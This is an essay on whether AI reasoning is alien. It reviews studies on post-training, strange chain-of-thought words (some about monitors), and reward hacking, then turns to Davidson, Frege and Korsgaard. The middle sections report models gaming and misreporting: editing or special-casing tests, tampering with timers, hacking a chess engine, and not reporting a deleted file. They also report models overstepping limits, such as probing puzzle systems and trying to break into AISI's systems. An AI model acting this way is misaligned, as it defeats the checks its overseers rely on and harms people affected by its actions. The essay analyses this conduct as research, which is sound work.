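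Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, argue that post-training shifts models from what people do towards what people approve of. They compared how well 120 pretrained models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value each round. Across all the games, the pretrained models predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

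The result reversed when players had no history with each other. Post-trained models did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-off games and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In the bargaining game, they won 61 to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues think this pattern arises because the people who rate models' answers prefer fair and cooperative behaviour, while real players bluff and retaliate. If post-training had simply damaged the models' knowledge of people, they should have done worse everywhere.

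However, Shapira and colleagues use "normative" both for what people approve of and for what game theory recommends. In the one-off games, they measured agreement with game theory. The post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with game theory's equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the pretrained models. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to betray the other player, which is not usually considered a social norm. The study also measured how well models predict people's behavior, and a model that predicts retaliation would not necessarily retaliate itself.

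### One answer where people would give several

Post-training can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. Across seven such tasks, it gave a single answer in over 94% of calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

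The model could still describe the right distribution. Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to make two distributions match. Across five tasks, the error averaged 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call and 0.03 when it listed the probabilities in a single call.

Making the sampling more random can't fix this. Programs usually divide a model's token scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. On some tasks, GPT-4o's top two scores were more than 14 apart, which makes the odds over a million to one in favor of the top token. With a gap of 14, a 70/30 split would require a temperature T where 14 / T = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85, so T is about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

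Jang and colleagues traced much of the problem to post-training. In three model families, the average error was about 0.2 before instruction training and between 0.34 and 0.54 after it. In another family, OLMo-2, the error rose at each of three post-training stages, from 0.24 to 0.44. More pretraining on code did not increase the error. The models were unreliable even before post-training.

People are also bad at choosing at random, and many say 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10. But a hundred people will give a range of answers, while a hundred calls to one model may all return the same number. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions as 100 different people, its answers were 0.46 away from the real results on average. When it instead described how the public would answer, it was 0.22 away.

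A model can know about an option and almost never propose it. If post-training cut the rate at which a model edits failing tests from 4% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one edited test in 50 tries would fall from 87% to about 5%, though the model could still explain that some programmers edit tests. Training that rewarded the model only for passing tests might instead lead it to edit the tests every time.

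### Strange words in the working

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to free a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from human ways of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, explains that human examples might keep a model from finding "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". The developers took a pretrained model and rewarded it only for correct answers and for marking off its working from its answer. They also applied a weak penalty for diverging from a reference model, but replaced that reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could gradually move far from its starting point.

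The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It learned to check its work and try other approaches, as a good mathematics teacher would recommend. It also began writing "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. Oddly, it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single solution.

Mixing languages may have helped the model a little. When the developers also rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, its performance fell slightly. Perhaps some steps were easier in one language than in the other, but the new reward could also have hurt performance by competing with the reward for correct answers. Mixing languages isn't alien, since bilingual people do it too.

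OpenAI's reasoning model o3 developed a stranger vocabulary. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common during reward training and increasingly referred to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model. Researchers could work out what these words meant by reading many examples, so the words probably contribute to the reasoning. It is less clear what words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" contribute to the garbled passages where they sometimes appear.

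The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that reasoning like this gives him an impression of a "strange, alien mind", though he thinks how to interpret it remains an open question. A reader discussing *The unintelligibility is ours* compared o3's reasoning from before safety training to personal notes, which can be hard for anyone else to follow.

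*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of strange chains of thought, and more than one could apply to the same model. Each suggests something researchers could look for.

| Possible cause | What you would expect to find |
|---|---|
| A more efficient private language | Removing the strange words greatly lowers accuracy |
| An accidental by-product of training | Removing them makes little or no difference |
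| A way to break out of a rut | They come in long runs, and removing them lowers accuracy somewhat |
| An attempt to hide reasoning from people | They are more common when people are likely to be checking |
| Random drift | Requiring ordinary language costs nothing |
| A clash between two learned habits | They appear mostly on unusual questions |

By-products can arise because reward training methods such as GRPO make every token in a high-scoring answer more likely, including any that contributed nothing. If a model happens to repeat a word after some good reasoning, training reinforces both the reasoning and the repetition. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing the socks he won in.

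The evidence counts against the idea that models deliberately hide their reasoning. According to 1a3orn, the word "marinade" appeared in o3's reasoning on science puzzles about 8,300 times as often as in ordinary text, compared with about 6,900 times as often on tests of its alignment, where people would be more likely to check. Random drift alone also seems unlikely, because making DeepSeek's model keep to one language slightly reduced its performance.

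Removing the strange words does not conclusively test whether they help the model reason. A commenter on 1a3orn's post pointed out that the model then has to continue from text it would not normally have written, which could lower its accuracy even if the words did nothing.

Written reasoning in ordinary English doesn't prove that a model reasons like a human either. OpenAI warns that penalising a model for unwanted reasoning in this text may make it better at avoiding detection.

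### Reasoning without words

*Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models deliberately designed to reason in invented tokens instead of human words before answering in ordinary language. During reward training, a model came to use a few of these tokens very often and most of them rarely, roughly the pattern that words follow in human languages. 1a3orn expects this pattern if strange tokens form a working language, but many other processes also produce it. Cutting the reasoning off after 32 tokens lowered accuracy, so the later tokens apparently contributed to the answers. The same cut lowered accuracy much more in models that reasoned in words.

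A model can also reason without tokens. Normally, the network produces a long list of numbers, called a vector. The program uses the vector to choose one token, which becomes the next input. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector can carry far more. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta built Coconut, which feeds the vector straight back into the network. They first trained a small model on written solutions and then replaced more and more of the written steps with vectors.

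Coconut solved 97% of a set of logic puzzles that required searching through many possible steps, while the same model reasoning in words solved about 78%. Coconut did worse on school mathematics problems, solving 34% compared with 43%. Hao and colleagues found signs that a vector could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas written reasoning usually has to follow one at a time.

It is unclear whether these unreadable vectors contain alien reasoning or hardly any reasoning at all. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that altering Coconut's vectors had little effect on its answers, while altering written reasoning had a much larger effect. It also reports that Coconut often relied on accidental patterns in the questions.

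### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want AI to depend much less on human examples. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers are running out of useful human data and that such data can't contain discoveries people haven't made. They expect future agents to learn mainly by acting in the world over months or years and observing the results.

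Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. A system that had learned to reason from the people of 300 years ago might have explained everything with Newton's mechanics, and it could have got further only by testing its ideas against the world. Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

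Checking a proof is easier than checking whether an agent has helped someone. Silver and Sutton suggest basing an agent's rewards on measurements, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, and letting the user's feedback adjust how much each measurement counts. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in 2025 that they had no adequate plan for keeping such an agent from pursuing its reward against people's wishes. For example, an agent that depends on its user's approval might learn to deceive the user. Learning could also be slow, since a health assistant may have to wait months to find out whether its advice worked.

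An agent that learned from experience could still learn human norms. Silver and Sutton expect people to be part of its environment, so it could learn from their reactions, as a junior programmer learns from a colleague's irritation. This would be closer to human conditioning than reading about irritated colleagues is. But the agent would learn a norm only if the people around it noticed violations and enforced it.

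Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build systems that learn from experience. Andrew Zhao and colleagues had already built Absolute Zero in 2025, in which a language model invents programming problems and then tries to solve them. A computer checks the answers by running the code. The reward for inventing a problem favours those that are hard but possible for the model to solve. It is zero if the model never solves the problem, and otherwise 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, so a problem solved in a quarter of attempts gives a reward of 0.75.

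Absolute Zero needs no human-written problems, but it starts from a pretrained model. While inventing a problem, a version based on Llama wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The model probably learned to write like that from human fiction, though it may sound alien.

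## When a model breaks the rules to reach a goal, is it missing the norm or ignoring it?

Schneier would say that an AI system that edits a failing test has no idea it is cheating. This explanation is ignorance, meaning that nothing in the system represents the norm. A second explanation is idle knowledge, in which the system represents the norm but the norm doesn't affect what it does. The third is override, in which the system takes the norm into account but breaks it because something else outweighs it.

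People break rules for all three reasons. A child at the keyboard may not know what a software test is for. A tired programmer may edit one without thinking, though she would be embarrassed if a colleague pointed it out. Volkswagen's engineers knew the rules on emissions and broke them. The three explanations predict different responses to simple questions and instructions.

| Explanation | Asked if the act is cheating | Told not to cheat |
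|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Can't tell | Carries on, because it can't tell which acts are meant |
| Idle knowledge | Says yes | Mostly stops |
| Override | Says yes, perhaps even before acting | Stops only if the instruction outweighs the goal, and may look for another way round |

A model's answers to direct questions are weak evidence on their own, because a model can misdescribe itself. A more informative test is to keep the act and the reward the same, change only whether the act is allowed, and see what else changes.

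### Systems that never learned about cheating

Some of the clearest cases come from simulated evolution, in which a computer makes random changes to many candidate solutions and breeds from those with the best scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field. Several involve GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving programs that pass more tests. In one project, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which can't be out of order. In another, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and all its peers.

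Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved behaviour that looks even more like deceit. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves when they received them. When he varied the inputs, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them passed the test.

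Reinforcement learning produces similar results. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to put a red block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block upside down instead.

Ignorance of the norm fits all of these cases. GenProg worked by making random changes to a program and scoring the results, and neither the changes nor the score could contain a norm about answer keys. Nobody could have told it to stop cheating, so the researchers had to change the score or block the behaviour.

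Lehman and colleagues point out that experts often fail to penalise a solution because it is too ridiculous to occur to them. As Schneier would expect, the researchers hadn't considered that the files might be deleted. But these stories were collected because they were surprising, so they can't show how often such things happen. Krakovna and colleagues add that the same kind of search can produce a flipped block or AlphaGo's move 37, depending on whether the score captures what the designers want.

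### Language models with no honest way to win

Ignorance is much less plausible for language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about cheating. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of research engineering tasks. In one task, which rewarded fast code, o3 tampered with the timer. On a larger set of software tasks it cheated in fewer than 1% of runs, perhaps because it usually had no access to METR's scoring method. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, the answer was no each time.

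In another 2025 test, Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program too strong for them to beat, and gave them access to the files that stored the game. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won normally, while the earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. In one run, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, and not necessarily to win fairly, a distinction it could not have drawn without knowing about fair play.

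The chess result is still weak evidence of wrongdoing. The model was told to win, its opponent was a program, and a person given the same task might think it was a puzzle about computer files.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed much of this ambiguity by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. In the calendar example, the description would specify a program that returns the number of days in a month, but a test would require 30 for February 2024. The researchers told models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions.

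GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on repairs to real software, but only 2.9% of those based on short programming problems. Some models edited the tests. Others obeyed the ban on editing them but found other ways to pass, for example by writing code that treated the test inputs as special cases or redefining "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

### What instructions change

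On the short problems, the wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated. In a version with two tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions, but only 1% under strict ones that told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The strict instructions didn't say which tests were faulty, so the models had to work that out themselves. GPT-5 could evidently do this all along, but it seems not to have acted on that knowledge under the loose instructions.

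Strict wording helped less on the larger repair tasks, where GPT-5's cheating rate fell only from 66% to 54%. Letting it stop and ask for human help cut the rate further, to 9%, so much of its cheating seems to have happened because it had no accepted way to fail. The same option had far less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Other results look more like ignoring the norm than missing it. In *CS2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, four models faced an impossible sorting task. They often cheated even when the instructions forbade it, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest to avoid failing.

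*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but rose for four models. It also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the system that ran the puzzles. Someone who has misunderstood a rule will usually stop breaking it once you explain it, so the shift to another forbidden method suggests that the models that still cheated put the goal ahead of the rule.

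Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found signs in its own cybersecurity tests that models sometimes fail to use what they know about a norm and sometimes override it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least sometimes. The models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. When AISI asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and often said they were allowed.

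These last answers don't fit neatly into the table. A model may know the norm against cheating but misjudge whether it covers a particular action, as o1-preview arguably did at chess, or it may be making excuses. We can't tell which from the answers alone.

Varying how long a model reasons is another way to test whether it fails to apply a norm it knows or overrides it. If cheating is a thoughtless habit, more reasoning should reduce it, but if it is a considered choice, more reasoning might increase it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared six models at low and high reasoning effort. All six cheated more overall at high effort, though the margins of error overlapped for three of them, and every model cheated less in at least one setting. The result weakly supports override. Similarly, in Phillips and Cushman's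 experiments, people were more willing to call an immoral action possible when they had time to reflect.

### When cheating spreads to other misconduct

The best evidence that models represent the norm is that their later behavior depends on whether they had permission to break it. In Anthropic's late-2025 experiments, giving Claude permission to cheat on coding tasks kept the cheating from spreading to other misconduct. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that models that learned to cheat despite strict warnings behaved much worse in other ways.

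Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an openly available Llama model. They rewarded it for passing faulty tests on 103 programming problems and gave it hints about how to cheat. By the end, it cheated nearly every time. They then put it in situations that invited other misconduct, such as blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Its misconduct had risen along with its cheating. They trained other copies with a note saying cheating was acceptable in this case. These copies also learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

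Both groups of models performed the same kind of act for the same reward, and only the note differed. If the network treated a test as just another file, the note would have been irrelevant and both groups should have turned out alike. The difference suggests that the network distinguishes forbidden cheating from permitted cheating, and that the distinction affects what it learns. The content of the note also matters. In related experiments, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that asking for the cheating during training helped keep it from becoming a habit, while unrelated instructions worked much worse.

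Permission doesn't always help. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. A model can also represent a norm without being motivated to follow it. It may have learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things, and then acted like such a person after cheating, as Marks and colleagues would predict. That explanation would still rule out ignorance of the norm.

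A further experiment shows why asking models about norms is unreliable. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a respectable way to find flaws. The model then praised hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. Yet after reward training without the permissive note, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. The documents changed what the model said about cheating but did not break the link between cheating and other misconduct.

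### How much depends on training

If language models already know what cheating is, later training should largely determine how often they do it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings, most of them unrelated to programming. Cheating rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. It roughly quadrupled on coding tasks and rose by 43% on the others. The training had used many coding problems, and rewarding models for passing tests can turn cheating from a rare way of passing them into a common one.

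Recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan runs agents through 25 everyday scenarios and counts the runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as cheating in 0.8% of runs. Two Google models released within a week of each other, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

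The companies behind all of these models train on vast amounts of human writing, so a lack of exposure to human norms can't explain the gaps. Greater ability doesn't seem to explain them either, as AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. AISI attributes much of the variation to training techniques. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes the company's renewed efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misconduct.

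### How often people cheat

These rates mean little without a human rate to compare them with. People also game targets. A teacher who corrects pupils' answer sheets is doing almost the same thing as a program that edits a failing test. In 2003, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago school tests for suspicious runs of identical answers and sudden gains that vanished the next year. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating responded strongly to incentives.

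One of the settings used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also has a close human counterpart. In it, a model is short of its sales quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales quotas, opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

In laboratory experiments, people cheat less than they could. Typically, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and higher numbers pay more. In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 such studies with more than 44,000 participants and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If each report paid its number in dollars, people who reported honestly would average $3.50, and people who always reported a six would get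 $6. Participants who took only a quarter of that possible gain would average about $4.10.

No published study seems to have given people the same impossible tasks as the models. A fair one would give programmers a contradictory test, several attempts, loose instructions and no colleague to ask. Many might edit the test. Most would probably complain first, which the looser instructions in *ImpossibleBench* didn't prompt the models to do. Until someone runs that study, we can't call GPT-5's 76% cheating rate inhuman, though it is far above the rate in Chicago's classrooms.

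AI agents can also pick up cheating from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough and had no earlier work to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Most also copied a cheat labeled "rejected".

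Children also learn from what others do, but they seem to pay more attention to disapproval than the agents in Vaid's experiments did. Seeing the cheat affected those agents more than seeing it rejected. In a 1965 experiment by the psychologist Albert Bandura, children watched a film of an adult attacking a doll. Those who saw the adult punished imitated the attack less than those who saw the adult rewarded or saw no consequences.

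### Which cases are alien

The evolved program that deleted the answer files comes closest to Schneier's description, since it had no way to distinguish a repair from a fraud. But calling its reasoning alien is odd, because it did no reasoning. A process can exploit a gap that its designer overlooked without reasoning, just as rain can leak through a gap that a roof's builder missed.

Language models reason about their tasks, and most of their cheating is familiar from people, such as inventing a missing summary, taking credit for a colleague's sale or looking up the answers. The effect of permission also has a human parallel, because a contract lets a security tester legally break into an office. "Dishonest" or "careless" usually describes these cases better than "alien".

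AI models' sense of proportion is harder to recognise as human. AISI once set up a cybersecurity puzzle incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. People have done worse for money or revenge, but someone with only a practice puzzle at stake would probably have reported that it was broken.

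## Are there philosophical limits to how alien reasoning can be?

The model that tried to break into AISI's systems had an odd sense of proportion, but people could easily tell what it was trying to do. Some philosophers think this was inevitable, because behaviour that nobody could make sense of would not count as reasoning. Others think that anyone who reasons well enough will also accept certain moral norms. These claims are independent, since people might fully understand a mind's reasoning and still be appalled by its aims.

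### Making sense of a stranger

Many writers have suggested that people from different cultures or periods have different conceptual schemes, meaning systems of concepts so different that nobody could translate between them. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that this idea makes no sense, and pointed out that its supporters tend to undermine it with their own examples. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, held that the Hopi language contains a view of the world that can't be matched with English, and then used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

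Davidson's main argument is about how we interpret other people. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are similar boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. Either your friend has misjudged the mast or he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. You have to assume something about what he believes to work out what his words mean, and vice versa.

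With a complete stranger, you know neither what she believes nor what her words mean. Davidson thought the only way to begin is to assume that she is right about most things. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, and Davidson wrote that it "is forced on us". If she says "plok" whenever it rains, you can guess that "plok" means it is raining only if you assume she can tell when it is. If most of her beliefs could be false, "plok" could mean anything. You can still find that she is wrong about some things, but only after you have found much that she is right about.

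If Davidson is correct, we could never have grounds for saying that somebody's beliefs or concepts were wholly unlike ours. We couldn't interpret the sounds such a person made, so we would have no reason to think they were a language. Davidson considers a possible counterexample in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian is too different from English for us to translate. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them.

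The weak point in Davidson's argument is the step from what we could recognise to what could exist. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They can talk and learn about the world, but they will never understand general relativity. A philosopher among them could use the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that nothing lies beyond their concepts. Nagel thought we might be in the same position relative to more capable beings.

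Nagel's example shows that there may be truths we can't conceive of, but it is less convincing as an example of wholly alien reasoning. The nine-year-olds could understand a physicist when she asked for lunch or counted chairs, which would give them reason to suspect that her equations meant something too. Wholly alien reasoning would require a reasoner with whom we shared nothing, and Nagel doesn't describe one.

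Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science whom Davidson criticised, replied that translation is the wrong test. A historian can learn what eighteenth-century chemists meant by "phlogiston" without having a modern word for it, much as children learn their first language without translating it into another. Even some of Davidson's defenders doubt that his conclusion rests on charity. *Talking lions and lion talk* (1989) traces the conclusion to a further principle.

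Davidson's argument also allows much of a stranger's thinking to differ from ours. He accepts that one language may have words with no match in another, because everything else the speakers share lets them identify the gap. A stranger could agree with us about rain, boats, food, numbers and other people's feelings but disagree about nearly every question of right and wrong, and we would still have more than enough agreement to interpret her.

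### Beings with a different logic

In *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the logician Gottlob Frege imagined meeting beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours, and called their condition "a hitherto unknown type of madness". He was arguing against philosophers who took the laws of logic to be facts about human psychology. On their view, the law that every object is identical with itself means only that people can't help believing it, and other minds might believe the opposite. Frege said that if we met such minds, we would want to know who was right, and we couldn't settle that by studying anyone's psychology.

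Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, presents Frege's reply as a dilemma. If we say that the beings' judgements conflict with ours, we are already applying our logic to them, because two judgements conflict only if they can't both be true. By that logic, the beings are mistaken. If we say only that their judgements differ from ours, we so far have no more reason to credit them with thought than we have with two cows, which may moo differently without disagreeing.

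Conant argues that it is also confused to conclude that illogical thought is impossible. To rule something out, we have to understand what it would be, and Frege's reply was meant to show that there is nothing here to understand. Conant takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's early work the view that nobody has yet given the words "illogical thought" a meaning. He contrasts this with René Descartes's view that God could have made contradictions true, although our minds can't grasp how. For Descartes, logic limits what human minds can grasp, but other possibilities lie beyond it. Conant thinks that this idea only seems to make sense.

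People have been wrong before about what is inconceivable, which is one reason to hesitate before setting limits on how alien reasoning can be. Hilary Putnam's example was the belief that nobody could return to their starting point by travelling in a straight line in a constant direction. This belief once seemed as certain as anything in geometry, but modern physics allows such a journey. Putnam nevertheless came to think that at least one principle was safe from revision, namely that not every statement is both true and false. He later decided that it makes no clear sense even to ask whether such a principle could be revised.

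Some human reasoners already reject standard laws of logic. Intuitionist mathematicians don't accept that every statement is either true or false, and some philosophers think that a few contradictions are true, such as the one produced by "This sentence is false." Their colleagues can follow their arguments because both groups keep most of the usual rules. Frege's dilemma therefore applies to a reasoner who shares none of our logic, but not to one who differs on a law or two.

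Even a shared logic might not be enough for understanding. Wittgenstein writes in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Shortly before, he describes visitors who master the language of a country with strange traditions and still find its people baffling. On one reading, we could translate the lion's sentences but would not see the point of saying them, because lions live so differently from us.

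Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, are "reasonably optimistic" about talking to lions, because lions seem to them a lot like us in many of the ways that matter. A lion that said it was hungry and that one of the zebras was limping would be easy to understand. They find it harder to imagine talking to the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. The ocean has no obvious goals and doesn't obviously keep track of anything in the world.

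### Concepts that people lack

Cappelen and Dever wrote about lions because they wanted to know whether AI systems could have alien content, meaning outputs or internal states that stand for things no human word or thought stands for. Suppose people in some town are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and court rulings, and finds that one factor explains the deaths. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent period of high pressure as instances of this factor. It may have found something real that doesn't fit "disease", "pollution" or any other category we have.

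We would at least know that the system was sorting things into a category, and we might learn the category from enough examples. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a system that makes maps and keeps redesigning its methods. It might combine distance, time and political relations in ways that meant less and less to us, until we could no longer tell that it was making maps.

Davidson would ask what reason we have to say that these maps mean anything. Cappelen and Dever give two answers. First, we might be able to see that a system sorts objects intelligently even if none of our categories sort them the same way. Second, Davidson's method requires a speaker with beliefs and desires, which AI systems may not have, so the method's failure on them wouldn't show that their outputs have no content. The second answer is risky, because the more of a speaker's features we deny a system, the harder it is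 to say why its states mean anything.

They accept that some limit is needed. In their example, Alex claims that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing. When Beth objects that rocks have no beliefs or intentions, Alex answers that rocks get their meanings from the position of their quartz crystals instead. His answer is unconvincing because nothing about the crystals explains why they would mean snow. Anyone who says that an AI system has alien content has to explain how its states do what meanings do, such as guide action or help someone judge whether the system has made a mistake.

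If a system did have such content, we could still make some use of it. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for the nearest human idea, much as "I am in pain" reports what "ouch" expresses without meaning quite the same thing. We could also adopt the new concept. We could introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever makes the system's red light flash, but that alone would teach us very little, just as someone who knows no Greek could give a name to the meaning of a line of Homer without understanding the line. To use the concept, we would need the right connection to it, and Cappelen and Dever admit that we may not know what that connection is.

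In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund thinks that a new category is only mildly strange. He compares it to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. The word would be odd to use but would work like any other adjective. Eklund reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure, such as one whose sentences contain nothing like names or descriptions, or one whose statements are neither true nor false.

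Eklund warns that a language can be more or less alien than it looks. A language made up entirely of names looks alien, but if "Socrates Plato" means that Socrates is Plato, it is only an unusual way of writing an ordinary sentence. An AI system's ordinary English could also, in principle, hide an alien structure, though Eklund thinks this may well be false of today's systems. Davidson held that every sentence must say something about something, but Eklund points out that he seems to have considered only familiar languages. Eklund believes that alien languages are possible because he has found no good argument against them, but he doesn't claim to have found a clear example.

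Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, a chatbot's sentences have no content of their own to translate, whether alien or human.

### Whether reason requires our norms

None of these arguments shows that a reasoner must share our morality. Immanuel Kant made the more ambitious claim that a person who acts wrongly is being irrational, and Christine Korsgaard defends a modern version of it in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). A cat that wants a fish goes after it, but a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act. Answering that question requires a standard. Korsgaard says this standard comes from the person's practical identity, a description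 under which they value themselves, such as being a mother or a good programmer.

People can give up most of these identities. A programmer can change careers, and the standards of the trade will then matter less to her. But she can't stop needing some identity, because she will still have to decide which of her desires to act on. Korsgaard infers that anyone who values any identity must also value being the kind of creature that needs one, which she calls valuing one's humanity. She adds that reasons are by nature shareable, as the meanings of words are, so the programmer must value other people's humanity as well as her own. If this is right, a reflective reasoner who cared nothing for others would contradict herself.

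Critics have challenged each step. The philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out that a Mafioso also has a practical identity, with a strict code of honour that may require him to kill someone. Korsgaard agreed that he would have a kind of obligation, but thought that further reflection would lead him to give up the role. It is hard to see why it must, since he could value his own ability to choose and see other people's as their concern. David Enoch objected in 2006 that even if nobody can count as an agent without accepting certain norms, someone could ask why being an agent matters. That person might be content to be a "shmagent", who does nearly everything that agents do but doesn't accept the norms.

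Moral realists think that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone believes, which gives them a simpler reason to expect agreement. Mathematicians who never met would all discover that there is no largest prime, and on this view careful moral thinkers would also tend to reach the same answers. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences.

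Sharon Street has argued that evolution makes it harder to believe in moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them. People value their children's survival at least partly because ancestors who did so left more descendants. If moral truths had nothing to do with survival, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have led us to them. She cites Charles Darwin's suggestion that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Realists reply that evolution also gave us a general ability to reason, which lets us correct the moral beliefs we inherited, as it has let us correct our intuitions about physics.

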